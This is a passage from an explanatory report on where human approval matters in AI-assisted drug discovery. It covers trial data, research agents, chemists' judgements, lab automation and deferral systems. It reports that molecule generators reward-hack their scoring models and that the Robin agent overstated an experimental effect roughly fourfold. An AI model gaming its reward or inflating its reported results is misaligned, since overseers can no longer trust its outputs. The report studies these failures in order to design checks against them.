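| Testing in cells and animals | Suggested experiments and analyses of the results | Biologists and toxicologists | Effects on cells, then on animals |
| Trials in people | Suggested diseases, doses or groups of patients | The company, with regulators and ethics committees | Safety in phase 1, signs of benefit in phase 2, confirmation in phase 3 |

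### What the shortlist leaves out

Software rejects most molecules before anyone makes them. Suppose 100 of the million molecules in a company's library are active against its target, and a model finds 80 percent of the active molecules and wrongly passes 0.1 percent of the rest.

| | Active | Inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the library | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| On the shortlist | 80 | about 1,000 | about 1,080 |
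| Rejected | 20 | about 998,900 | about 998,920 |

This model is useful because about one molecule in 14 on its shortlist is active, compared with one in 10,000 in the library. But about 93 percent of the molecules it recommends are inactive, because inactive molecules are so common that wrongly passing just 0.1 percent of them adds a thousand to the shortlist. If the model wrongly passed 1 percent, the shortlist would grow to about 10,000 molecules and still contain only 80 active ones.

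Testing the shortlist exposes the false leads. But nobody makes the 20 active molecules that the model rejected, so no test shows that rejecting them was a mistake. Losing them may not matter if there is a good drug among the other 80. It matters more if the 20 share a feature, such as a structure that was rare in the training data, because the company then loses a whole family of possible drugs.

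The car-parts retailer measured its buyers' mistakes by ignoring some of their overrides at random. A random check of rejected molecules hardly works, because only one in 50,000 is active. Testing 1,000 of them would have about a 2 percent chance of finding even one. The company could instead hide some known active molecules in the library and count how many the model passes. That probably overstates how well the model finds active molecules, since the known ones tend to resemble those it was trained on.

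Laboratory tests also produce errors. Suppose a first test in cells detects 90 percent of active molecules and gives a false positive for 5 percent of inactive ones. About 72 active and 50 inactive molecules from the shortlist would then test positive. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test, preferably with a different method that won't produce the same errors.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the drug's target and the molecule.

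The company trained its target-finding software on data from patients with lung fibrosis and on text such as scientific reports and trial results, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. Researchers then applied filters, including one for targets likely to lead to small, patentable molecules, so the shortlist reflected people's commercial and biological judgements. This process identified TNIK, a protein that no treatment for the disease had yet targeted. A second program generated molecules to block TNIK.

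People then made the drug and tested it in animals and in 78 healthy volunteers. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for formal safety testing. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives an average of 13 months across its projects and 2.5 to 4 years for the industry.

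*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients in China took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025). The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 mg once a day (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 millilitres with the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

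That result is promising, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of 119 millilitres, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to almost 250. Testing three dosing schedules also made it more likely that at least one would look good by chance.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial. The trial will enrol 320 patients across China and treat them for 52 weeks, according to Drug Target Review. Its main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. Until the results are out, nobody knows whether AI chose a good target. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found that by October the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

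### Research agents and the people who tested their ideas

Robin, a group of AI agents from the research laboratory FutureHouse, looks for new uses for existing drugs. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease to treat, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature, proposed ten possible mechanisms and chose one, which was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It then ranked 30 drugs that might do this.

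Staff tested the top five on cells. They used fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had proposed for the cells to absorb, because the beads were easier to get. They then uploaded the results and told Robin which kind of analysis to run. Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and proposed more drugs. Staff tested ten of these. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

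FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), describes the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven". The technical paper describes a larger human role. Specialists compared pairs of proposals, and their choices shaped the instructions for the model that ranked the drugs. The analysis agent also depended heavily on instructions from specialists.

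Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, but a scientist who analysed the same data found only a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an account written after the work was published in *Nature* in May 2026, gives 1.89-fold for Robin, much closer to the scientist's figure. Ripasudil looked useful either way, but an estimate four times too high could push a drug ahead of better candidates. The experiment had produced usable data, but the AI had misinterpreted them. If the same system proposes a drug and interprets the test, the experiment is a much weaker check unless someone else analyses the data.

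Rodriques and colleagues report that later tests in human retinal cells supported the approach. Their work has not yet included tests of ripasudil in patients with the disease.

Google's Co-Scientist, also a group of agents, generates scientific hypotheses and ranks them by having models debate them. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked it to search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. Cancer specialists received its 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and chose five to test. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells.

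The researchers next asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave it no expert feedback while it worked. Specialists picked three drugs from its list, and one of them, KIRA6, was effective. Comparing this result with the earlier three out of five cannot show whether the feedback helped, because too few drugs were tested and the second task was harder. The study also cannot show whether the specialists chose well from the first list, because it reports no tests of the 25 candidates they passed over.

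The KIRA6 result also varies by cell type. In one type of leukaemia cell, a concentration of 10 nanomolar was enough to halve growth, compared with 180 in non-leukaemia cells, which suggests that some dose could kill those cancer cells and spare healthy ones. But two of the other three leukaemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to work against them would damage healthy cells first.

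Another of the drugs, binimetinib, shows how a specialist can catch a problem that tests on isolated cells cannot reveal. It worked at very low concentrations in most of the leukaemia cells, but an earlier phase 2 trial had found limited benefit in patients who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist first suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. When the researchers later asked the system which patients the drug would suit, it chose frail people who had already had many treatments, on the grounds that binimetinib would interact less with their other medicines. That may be right about the interactions, but these patients are much like those who had benefited little in the earlier trial. A doctor who knew that trial could point this out before anyone designed a new one.

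In a separate study of liver scarring, the AI chose better drug targets than a scientist did. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist for targets among the proteins that control gene activity. It suggested three, and one of the scientists picked two others from the literature. In tiny lab-grown livers, drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, while drugs against the scientist's two targets did not reduce scarring.

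The comparison was small, with only five targets and one scientist. One of the scientist's targets had looked promising in two earlier mouse studies, so either those studies or the tests on lab-grown livers were misleading. Guan and colleagues blame poor laboratory models for much of the field's lack of progress. They consider their model better because it contains more of the relevant cell types, but only trials in patients can show whether its results apply to people.

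### How often do AI-assisted drugs succeed in people?

The best recent figures come from the research institute of IQVIA, a health data company. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75 percent of AI-assisted drugs at small companies succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three-year period, a substantially higher rate than similar companies achieved without AI. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few drugs had completed phase 3 to compare. The institute checked that AI had played a part in each project, which makes the comparison more trustworthy but leaves a small sample. Industry-wide success rates did not change.

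An older BCG analysis is the source of the 80 to 90 percent phase 1 success rate that companies often quote. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, that figure rests on 21 successes among 24 molecules, which would fit a true rate anywhere from about 69 to 96 percent. The same analysis found a phase 2 success rate of about 40 percent. ProMarket describes that rate as ordinary for the industry, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with a current industry average of 29 percent, which makes it look like an advantage. The sample is too small to show whether the rate is above average, since four successes in ten trials, for example, would fit any true rate between about 17 and 69 percent.

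*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule's properties, such as whether people tolerate it and how their bodies absorb and clear it. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target protein helps patients, and if it doesn't, even a well-designed molecule fails. On this reading, AI has improved molecule design more than the understanding of disease.

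*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a less flattering explanation from Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI projects involve familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Roland's comparison does not rule this out, because it matches companies by type and size. In the largest share of its AI projects, the software designed a molecule, typically for a target that researchers already knew.

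Suppose the phase 1 advantage is real and 100 drugs enter trials. With success rates of 50 percent in phase 1 and 40 percent in phase 2, 20 drugs get through both phases and 30 fail in phase 2. If the phase 1 rate rises to 85 percent and the phase 2 rate stays the same, 34 get through both and 51 fail in phase 2. The company has more drugs to take forward, but three drugs still fail in phase 2 for every two that succeed, and more patients take part in trials of drugs that do not work.

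Some of these failures involved targets or uses that AI had suggested. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a Verge Genomics candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that never got beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that REC-994, from Recursion Pharmaceuticals, showed limited benefit. But success rates cannot show how much of any result is due to the software, because scientists decided which of its candidates went into trials.

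### Do experiments make human approval less important?

One argument for replacing human approval with experiments is that a confident explanation cannot change a measurement, though it swayed the doctors in the diagnosis trials. Scientists can also reject good candidates, and the liver study gives some reason to doubt their instincts. If a laboratory could test every suggestion for a few pence, a chemist's approval of each one would add little beyond a check for hazardous molecules that nobody should make.

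Laboratories can't test every drug candidate, and AI adds more candidates to test. Robin and Co-Scientist each produced a list of 30 drugs, and staff tested only five from each. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as expensive and slow, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. If ideas keep getting easier to generate while tests stay slow, the bottleneck moves from finding candidates to testing them.

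When tests are scarce, a chemist's judgement can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose the laboratory can test 50 molecules a month, so the shortlist of 1,080 would take almost 22 months. A chemist reviews it first and removes half of the inactive molecules, but also one in ten of the active ones. That leaves 72 active and about 500 inactive molecules, which take about 11 months to test. The company saves about 10 months and loses eight active molecules. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many active molecules it needs. A chemist who removed half of both kinds would save about the same time, but would do no better than discarding molecules at random.

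The case for relying on experiments weakens as they become more expensive and begin to involve people. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $671 million for the three phases of trials, including the cost of failures. Patients in a failed trial may also suffer side effects or miss the chance to join a better one. The software company Schrödinger discovered the danger of its drug SGR-2921 only by giving it to patients in a trial, and stopped development in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs.

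Too much caution is also harmful, because a drug that is never tested helps no one. Researchers can reconsider a rejected molecule later because, unlike a donated organ, it does not deteriorate. A company that keeps its model's scores and its chemists' reasons for their choices can retrain the model on the first test results, score the million molecules again and perhaps recover some of the 20 it missed.

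## Which drug-discovery steps need a person's approval beforehand?

Approval beforehand matters most for steps that can hurt someone before a test result reveals the danger, such as making a compound that could explode or giving a volunteer a dose that could be toxic. It matters less for rejecting a molecule, because the company can return to it later. Approval can also save money when tests are scarce, provided the person chooses better than an automatic filter would.

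### How a molecule generator exploits its scoring model

A molecule generator proposes new chemical structures, and a separate scoring model estimates how well each one meets the developers' aims. Developers often train the generator in a loop:

1. The generator proposes a batch of molecules.
2. The scoring model gives each molecule a score.
3. Training makes the generator more likely to propose molecules like those with high scores.
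4. The loop repeats, often hundreds of times.

The scoring model was trained on a limited set of molecules, so it tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar structures. The loop rewards high scores whether or not they are accurate. Suppose 1,000 molecules all deserve a score of 5, and the model's estimates typically miss by 1. The highest estimate will be about 8.2, entirely because of error. With a million molecules, it will be about 9.9. The generator then produces more molecules like the one the model most overestimated, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

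Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, trained a scoring model on 240 molecules to predict activity against a dopamine receptor, a protein on brain cells. For the 500 top-scoring molecules from a molecule generator, the average predicted chance of activity was 93 percent. When a reference model that stood in for laboratory tests scored the same molecules, the average was 50 percent.

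The resulting molecules can be useless. Many generators rely on a docking score, a rough estimate of how well a molecule fits into a protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (Van den Broek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a generator can raise this score by adding long, flexible carbon chains, which touch more of the protein but make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross cell membranes. *Deep learning for molecular design* (2019) describes an early generator whose molecules were difficult to make or contained groups that would quickly break apart in the body.

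Developers can add more requirements to the score, but the generator may exploit those too. In *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers* (2023), one generator produced long strings of carbon and nitrogen atoms that scored highly. The researchers added terms for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, but after longer training some generators still produced unrealistic molecules with extreme scores. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* notes that the same flawed score does less damage when it is used only to rank molecules already generated.

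Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, use an automatic limit. Their generator had to optimise three properties of a possible cancer drug: activity against the target, stability in the body and ability to cross membranes. If the three properties have equal weight, the reward is

(*v*₁*v*₂*v*₃)^(1/3) if *s*ᵢ ≥ *ρ*ᵢ for all three properties, and 0 otherwise

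Here *v*ᵢ is how desirable the predicted property is, from 0 to 1, and *s*ᵢ is the molecule's similarity to the closest one in the training data for that property's scoring model. A molecule gets a reward of zero if its similarity falls below the minimum, *ρ*ᵢ, for any property. Multiplying the three values also keeps two good properties from offsetting a bad one as much as they would in an ordinary average. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.43, whereas their average is 0.63.

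The software searched for the best minimums itself and selected 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. With these minimums, its designs included an approved drug. Without them, the generator produced molecules that looked little like known drugs against the same target, so their high predicted scores were unreliable. However, a similarity minimum also rejects good molecules from unfamiliar families, and finding those is often the reason for using a generator.

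People can also contribute by spotting a pattern and writing a rule against it. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a generator of crystals, rather than drugs, that exploited a loophole in its scoring by producing structures made of a single element. Its developers closed the loophole by penalising every such structure, so nobody had to reject them one at a time.

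### Do chemists choose better than the filter?

Automatic filters still leave many molecules that need expert evaluation, according to *MolVE*. Chemists can strike out the bad ones, but the software can also learn from their choices. At the drug company Novartis, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists, who saw two molecules at a time and picked the one they would follow up. A model then gave each molecule a score, as rating systems do for chess players. If molecules A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a chemist prefers A is

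1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance.

The chemists often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.40 in one preliminary round and 0.32 in another, roughly equivalent to two chemists choosing the same molecule 70 and 66 percent of the time. When chemists saw a pair of molecules again, they scored about 0.6 for agreement with their own earlier choice. Choung and colleagues describe agreement as weak in earlier studies, including *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012).

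Some disagreement is reasonable, because the question was deliberately vague and had no correct answer. But it means that whether a molecule moves forward can depend on who reviews it. Novartis now uses the learned score to filter molecules without a manual check. This makes the choices more consistent, though not necessarily better, and the score can be exploited. When the researchers let a generator push the score beyond its usual range, some of the resulting molecules were odd or invalid.

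Agreement does not show that reviewers are right, either. In *Pyrite*, Srivastava, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked five chemists, with an average of more than ten years' experience, which of two predictions of how a molecule sits in a protein was closer to the structure measured by experiment. Pairs of chemists agreed 77 percent of the time, but the chemists were right in only 42 percent of comparisons for older structures and 45 percent for newer ones. These figures count the answer "about the same" as wrong. When the chemists did choose a prediction, they were right 51 percent of the time for older structures and 57 percent for newer ones, against 50 percent for guessing.

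One reason is that they often relied on the same misleading estimate of binding energy. The researchers had kept only predictions with good energy estimates, and among these, the prediction with the better estimate was usually the wrong choice. A second reviewer who relies on the same estimate adds little protection. On the newer pairs that the chemists judged, a simple statistical model was right 64 percent of the time, and a model using features that an AI agent designed was right 74 percent of the time.

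The comparison puts the chemists at a disadvantage, because the software had learned from older pairs with known answers and the chemists did much better when the two predictions differed more clearly. Still, the result is a good reason not to require a chemist to approve every prediction of this kind.

Chemists can also correct the scoring model directly. Nahal and colleagues had three chemists, all co-authors of the study, judge molecules that the dopamine-receptor model rated highly. The software picked the molecules for which the chemists' answers should most improve its predictions about the most promising candidates. Each chemist judged 50 molecules in each of three rounds, and the researchers retrained the model on the answers.

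| | No feedback | Chemist 1 | Chemist 2 | Chemist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average predicted chance of activity | 93% | 80% | 81% | 84% |
| Reference model's average | 50% | 55% | 49% | 74% |
| Average gap for each molecule, in percentage points | 42 | 25 | 32 | 10 |

All three chemists made the model less overconfident, but only the third clearly improved the molecules. The screen asked the first two how much they would "prioritize" a molecule, and they interpreted this differently from what the researchers meant. The first chemist, for example, favoured molecules that looked stable and easy to make. The researchers reworded the question for the third chemist, who also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

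*FRAGMENTA* (2025) tries to prevent such misunderstandings by clarifying vague feedback before changing the generator's aims. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) instead shows chemists properties such as binding strength and how long a drug stays in the body, and learns from their choices how they weigh these properties against each other.

The comparison closest to real work favours the chemists. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of TYR inhibitors from de novo molecular generation*, used AI to find a molecule that blocks an enzyme involved in skin pigmentation. Chemists and a generator then each tried to improve it.

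| | Chemists' designs | Generator's designs |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules made | 57 | 32 |
| More potent than the starting molecule | 34 (60%) | 15 (47%) |
| Not measurable because they dissolved poorly | 6 (11%) | 11 (34%) |

The difference in success rates could easily be due to chance. But the chemists' most potent molecule blocked the enzyme at less than a hundredth of the concentration the generator's best one needed. The chemists had noticed that several of the first AI molecules dissolved poorly, and designed theirs to avoid this problem. A better solubility filter might have given the generator some of the same advantage. Experts also helped select the generator's molecules, so the study did not test AI alone.

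These chemists designed molecules, which is a larger contribution than approving a list of them. Reviewers are most likely to help if they assess what the score leaves out. This includes, according to *The Chemical Imitation Game*, whether a molecule is affordable to make and new enough to patent. A company could reasonably ask a chemist to approve each batch on these grounds, and leave predictions such as binding position to whichever method has tested best.

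### Hazardous molecules

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues showed that someone could use a drug-design model to propose toxic agents. They made none of the molecules and published the result as a warning. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the work showed how easily this could be done, but not that the proposed molecules were as toxic as predicted.

Since then, researchers have proposed safeguards at several stages. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes "upstream" reviews of the risks and benefits of biological AI models. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers withholding some of the data used to train models, but drug designers need data on toxic molecules to avoid making them. Withholding data is also unlikely to stop a government, which could collect its own data and build its own models. According to the paper, however, small groups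 with moderate resources would probably need specialist suppliers such as chemical synthesis companies, so suppliers could stop some of these groups by screening orders.

An automatic check should block orders for chemicals already on a list of banned weapons, and no single employee should be able to override it. New molecules are harder to judge because intent can't be inferred from predicted toxicity. Many cancer drugs, for example, are poisonous by design. A person can ask who the customer is and what the molecule is for, then judge whether the answers make sense. The OPCW (2026), the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, included possible signs of misuse among the questions for its working group on AI.

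If a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year and its filter flags 1 percent of them, staff will have about four to investigate each working day, which is manageable. But if only one order a year is dangerous, they will see hundreds of false alarms for each real one. The supplier should therefore plant occasional test orders to check that staff still investigate flagged orders.

Drug companies also need approval before synthesis to prevent accidents. A molecule generator that exploits flaws in its scoring function may propose a reactive structure even when nobody intends harm. Software can flag known explosive or highly toxic groups, and a chemist who did not request the molecule can then decide whether the laboratory has the equipment to handle it. This approval has to come before synthesis because the person making the molecule bears the risk, whereas a judgement about which molecule looks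 most promising can wait.

### Laboratories that run by themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, software plans experiments and robots carry them out, sometimes overnight. *Safe-SDL* (2026) explains that ordinary laboratory safety rules assume someone is present to notice a problem and step in. It also warns that a language model can write valid instructions without understanding the physical danger.

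Developers therefore restrict what the software can do. In *PUDA* (2026), an AI agent chooses from a set of reviewed commands and fills in details, but can't rewrite the code that controls the equipment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulation that checks every run beforehand and rejects plans that would overfill a container, crash a robot arm or mix chemicals that could react dangerously. People review a reconstruction of the run afterwards, including video, and their corrections go into the system's training data.

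Software can enforce limits like these better than a person watching a screen, because it can check every movement before it happens. A person might not reach the stop button before a robot arm hits something. Having someone approve each command would also be impractical. If a robot makes five additions to each of 96 samples, approving all 480 commands at ten seconds each takes 80 minutes.

A person can more usefully approve the whole plan when it involves something new. A table of dangerous combinations protects the laboratory only from reactions that someone has entered in it, and it won't include a molecule that a generator has just designed. PUDA's agent can explain what it intends to do and wait for approval before it heats a reactor, applies a voltage or uses up samples. A laboratory could require this approval for every new reagent or higher temperature, and let the robots repeat approved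 procedures unattended.

Someone must also be able to stop a run, and stopping must leave the equipment safe. Cutting the power to a reaction that needs cooling could make it overheat, so the stop command should keep the cooling on. After a fault, one safeguard in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) resets only when a person takes responsibility for the robot's work area or a later run succeeds. The person must confirm this at the robot's own computer, where they can see whether a tube has spilled. A remote supervisor with only a status message might restart the robot while the fault is still there.

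### The first dose in people

Before a new drug reaches a person, software may have predicted how fast the body will clear it, whether it could disturb the heart's rhythm and whether it might damage the liver. These predictions can influence the starting dose, which laboratory tests researchers run first and which symptoms doctors watch for. Van den Broek and colleagues warn that the data behind such models are often inconsistent between laboratories. Interactions with other drugs and some kinds of liver damage are especially hard to predict.

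Part of the dose decision already follows a formula. Suppose rats tolerate 62 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without harm. A standard American conversion for body size divides this by 6.2, giving 10 milligrams per kilogram for a person, and a tenfold safety margin reduces that to 1 milligram per kilogram. Researchers also test other animals and normally use the result from the species that gives the lowest human dose.

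The company's scientists and doctors then decide whether to propose a trial, a regulator examines the evidence, and an ethics committee considers the risks to volunteers and what they will be told. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has 30 days to block the trial before it can begin. During the trial, its doctors, often with a safety committee, review the results of each dose before anyone receives a higher one.

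These reviews can fail. In 2006, six healthy men in London received an antibody called TGN1412 in a trial that a regulator and an ethics committee had approved. They received it within a short time of one another, at a dose 500 times lower than one that monkeys had tolerated, and all six became critically ill. The monkey tests had not predicted how human immune cells would respond.

An expert group that the British government set up afterwards recommended treating one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next. For drugs with a new and potentially dangerous mechanism, it also recommended calculating the starting dose from the smallest amount likely to have any effect. A reviewer needs no special insight to apply the waiting rule, which would probably have spared five of the six men. Deciding which drugs need the lower starting dose takes judgement, because someone has to recognise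 that the usual animal evidence may not apply.

AI predictions may soon carry more weight in this decision. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced plans to replace some animal testing of antibodies with other methods, including AI models of toxicity. Animal tests can also mislead, as TGN1412 showed, so the change need not make trials more dangerous. But before accepting a low predicted risk, a committee should ask how the model performed on similar drugs and require a test on human cells wherever one could prove the prediction wrong.

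## How can a system choose which cases a person should review?

So few new drugs reach a first human dose that a regulator can examine every one. A retailer whose software makes 10,000 ordering recommendations a day can't check them all. At three minutes each, the checks would take 500 hours, the full working day of more than 60 people. If the software flags 2 percent for review, staff have 200 cases to check, which takes ten hours.

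If the retailer has only eight hours of staff time a day, its backlog grows by 40 cases daily. Staff could keep up by spending 2.4 minutes on each case, but hurried reviewers probably miss more. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore sets a higher penalty for deferring a case when the queue is longer. On a busy day, the software should send staff only the cases where review is likely to matter most.

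Researchers have studied how many cases a system should hand over to people since at least 1970, the date of the earliest work on the subject cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026). They call the share of cases that a system answers by itself its coverage (*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, 2025). A system with lower coverage should make fewer errors in the answers nobody reviews.

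Suppose 300 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and 100 of those are among the 200 flagged. Coverage is 98 percent, and the error rate among unreviewed orders is about 2 percent instead of 3. If reviewers corrected every flagged error, 200 wrong orders would remain. If they caught only half of those errors and wrongly changed one in 25 of the correct recommendations they reviewed, 254 would remain. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, tests human review as part of the system instead of counting a deferred case as solved.

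### Which cases to flag

| What triggers a review | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| High value | Expensive mistakes | Small mistakes that add up, and cheap products that matter a lot to someone |
| Uncertainty | Close calls | Mistakes the model makes with confidence |
| Novelty | Cases unlike the training data | Mistakes in familiar cases |
| Random selection | Every kind of mistake, in proportion to how common it is | Most individual mistakes |

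A company can combine value and uncertainty by multiplying them. A £50,000 order with a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong puts £500 at risk, compared with £400 for a £2,000 order with a 20 percent chance. The company should also ask whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If a forecast could be anywhere from 380 to 420 cartons but the supplier sells only pallets of 500, the company will order one pallet either way, and a planner's time is better spent on other cases.

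Some mistakes pass all three tests. Suppose a supplier starts packing 24 bottles to a carton instead of 12, and nobody updates the record. The software orders twice as many bottles as the shop needs, but the order is an ordinary size for a familiar product, and the forecast is steady. If people check only flagged cases, nobody corrects the record. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* discusses systems with the same weakness, in which software learns the right answer only for cases it sends to a person.

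Random samples can reveal such mistakes. Checking 20 of each day's 9,800 unflagged orders takes one hour. If 2 percent are wrong, staff will find about eight errors in 20 working days, which would suggest a true error rate between 1 and 4 percent. The sample is useful for finding faults in the software, but it would not protect individual shops because staff would miss almost all of the roughly 4,000 wrong orders in that time.

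Uncertainty is also a poor reason to send a case to a person who would judge it less accurately than the software. The chemists who judged how molecules sit in a protein were less accurate than a simple statistical model, so sending them that model's doubtful cases might have made the results worse. Methods known as "learning to defer" are designed to avoid this by taking into account the likely errors of both the software and the person, and the cost of the person's time.

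Even the right person may only need to supply a missing fact, not make the decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) considers a case where software has a patient's vital signs and a doctor can take the patient's history. Suppose the vital signs and the history each have two possible results, and the four combinations are equally common and point to different diagnoses. Software with only the vital signs is right half the time, as is a doctor with only the history. Choosing between them doesn't help, because each lacks half the information. If the doctor enters the history and the software combines it with the vital signs, the diagnosis is always right. The car-parts buyers who corrected a forecast and left the stocking decision to an algorithm did something similar.

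### When should a kidney leave the normal order?

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, an October 2026 kidney study by Madeleine Pollack and colleagues, tests a system that defers a case to a person only when uncertainty could change the decision. The decision is whether staff should keep offering a kidney in match-run order or skip patients to place it faster. The researchers used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, leaving out donors whose records showed that staff had skipped patients. They built their models on 70 percent of the data, measured uncertainty on 15 percent and tested the system on the remaining 21,574 kidneys.

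The models estimate *p*, the chance that a centre accepts the kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the match run. By the hundredth patient, centres had accepted about 90 percent of the kidneys they would ever accept. Of the kidneys still unplaced, 58 percent were discarded.

Keeping a kidney in sequence has a cost of 1 if no centre accepts it early. Taking it out of sequence has a cost of *β* if a centre would have accepted it early, because patients lost their turn for nothing. The expected costs are therefore 1 − *p* for keeping the sequence and *βp* for leaving it. Keeping the sequence is at least as good when

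1 − *p* ≤ *βp*, or *p* ≥ 1/(1 + *β*)

The researchers set *β* at 0.5, which makes the threshold 2/3. A kidney with a 60 percent chance of early acceptance falls below the threshold and should leave the sequence, because the expected loss is 0.4 if it stays and 0.3 if it leaves.

Nobody knows the true *p*, so the system uses a range. Each of its rules describes a type of kidney. Using data set aside for measuring uncertainty, the researchers counted how often centres had accepted that type early and calculated a 99 percent confidence interval from the result. The system acts only if the whole interval is on one side of 2/3, as these two rules show.

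| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Main features of the kidney | KDPI between 78.5 and 90.5%, few scarred filters, recovered by 2019 | KDPI of 41.5% or less, but scarring in at least 10% of the tissue between the filters |
| Interval for *p* | 0.499 to 0.663 | 0.486 to 0.710 |
| Costs at the low end | Keep 0.501, leave 0.250 | Keep 0.514, leave 0.243 |
| Costs at the high end | Keep 0.337, leave 0.332 | Keep 0.290, leave 0.355 |
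| Result | Leave the sequence | No action |

Under rule A, leaving is cheaper throughout the interval, though only slightly at the high end. Under rule B, the cheaper choice changes partway through. People should also read the rules before using them. Rule A, for example, covers only kidneys recovered by 2019, so it could never apply to a new donor.

The width of an interval depends heavily on the number of past cases. Two other rules describe similar kidneys of middling quality that differ only in the donor's last creatinine result. The rule for the lower creatinine range is based on 788 kidneys and has an interval of 0.682 to 0.764, so the system keeps the sequence. The rule for the higher range is based on only 86 kidneys, and its interval, 0.377 to 0.645, is more than three times as wide. That interval is still entirely below the threshold, so the system recommends leaving the sequence.

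### How the two models are combined

The rules come from two models. One is a decision tree, which checks a series of facts about the donor and the kidney until it reaches a single rule. The other is a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. If a kidney matches several of the 80 rules, the model's interval runs from the lowest end of their intervals to the highest. If it matches none, the interval runs from 0 to 1 and the model makes no prediction.

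The system recommends an action if at least one model supports it and neither supports the opposite action. It defers if the models support opposite actions or if neither supports any action. The table compares how often the resulting decisions and those of a more complex model matched what had happened to the kidneys. The more complex model also uses many trees, but its predictions can't be explained as short rules.

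| Which model was confident? | Kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of the complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, for the same action | 17,121 (79.4%) | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Decision tree only | 1,689 (7.8%) | 0.565 | 0.658 |
| Forest rules only | 1,371 (6.4%) | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| Deferred | 1,393 (6.5%) | – | 0.704 |

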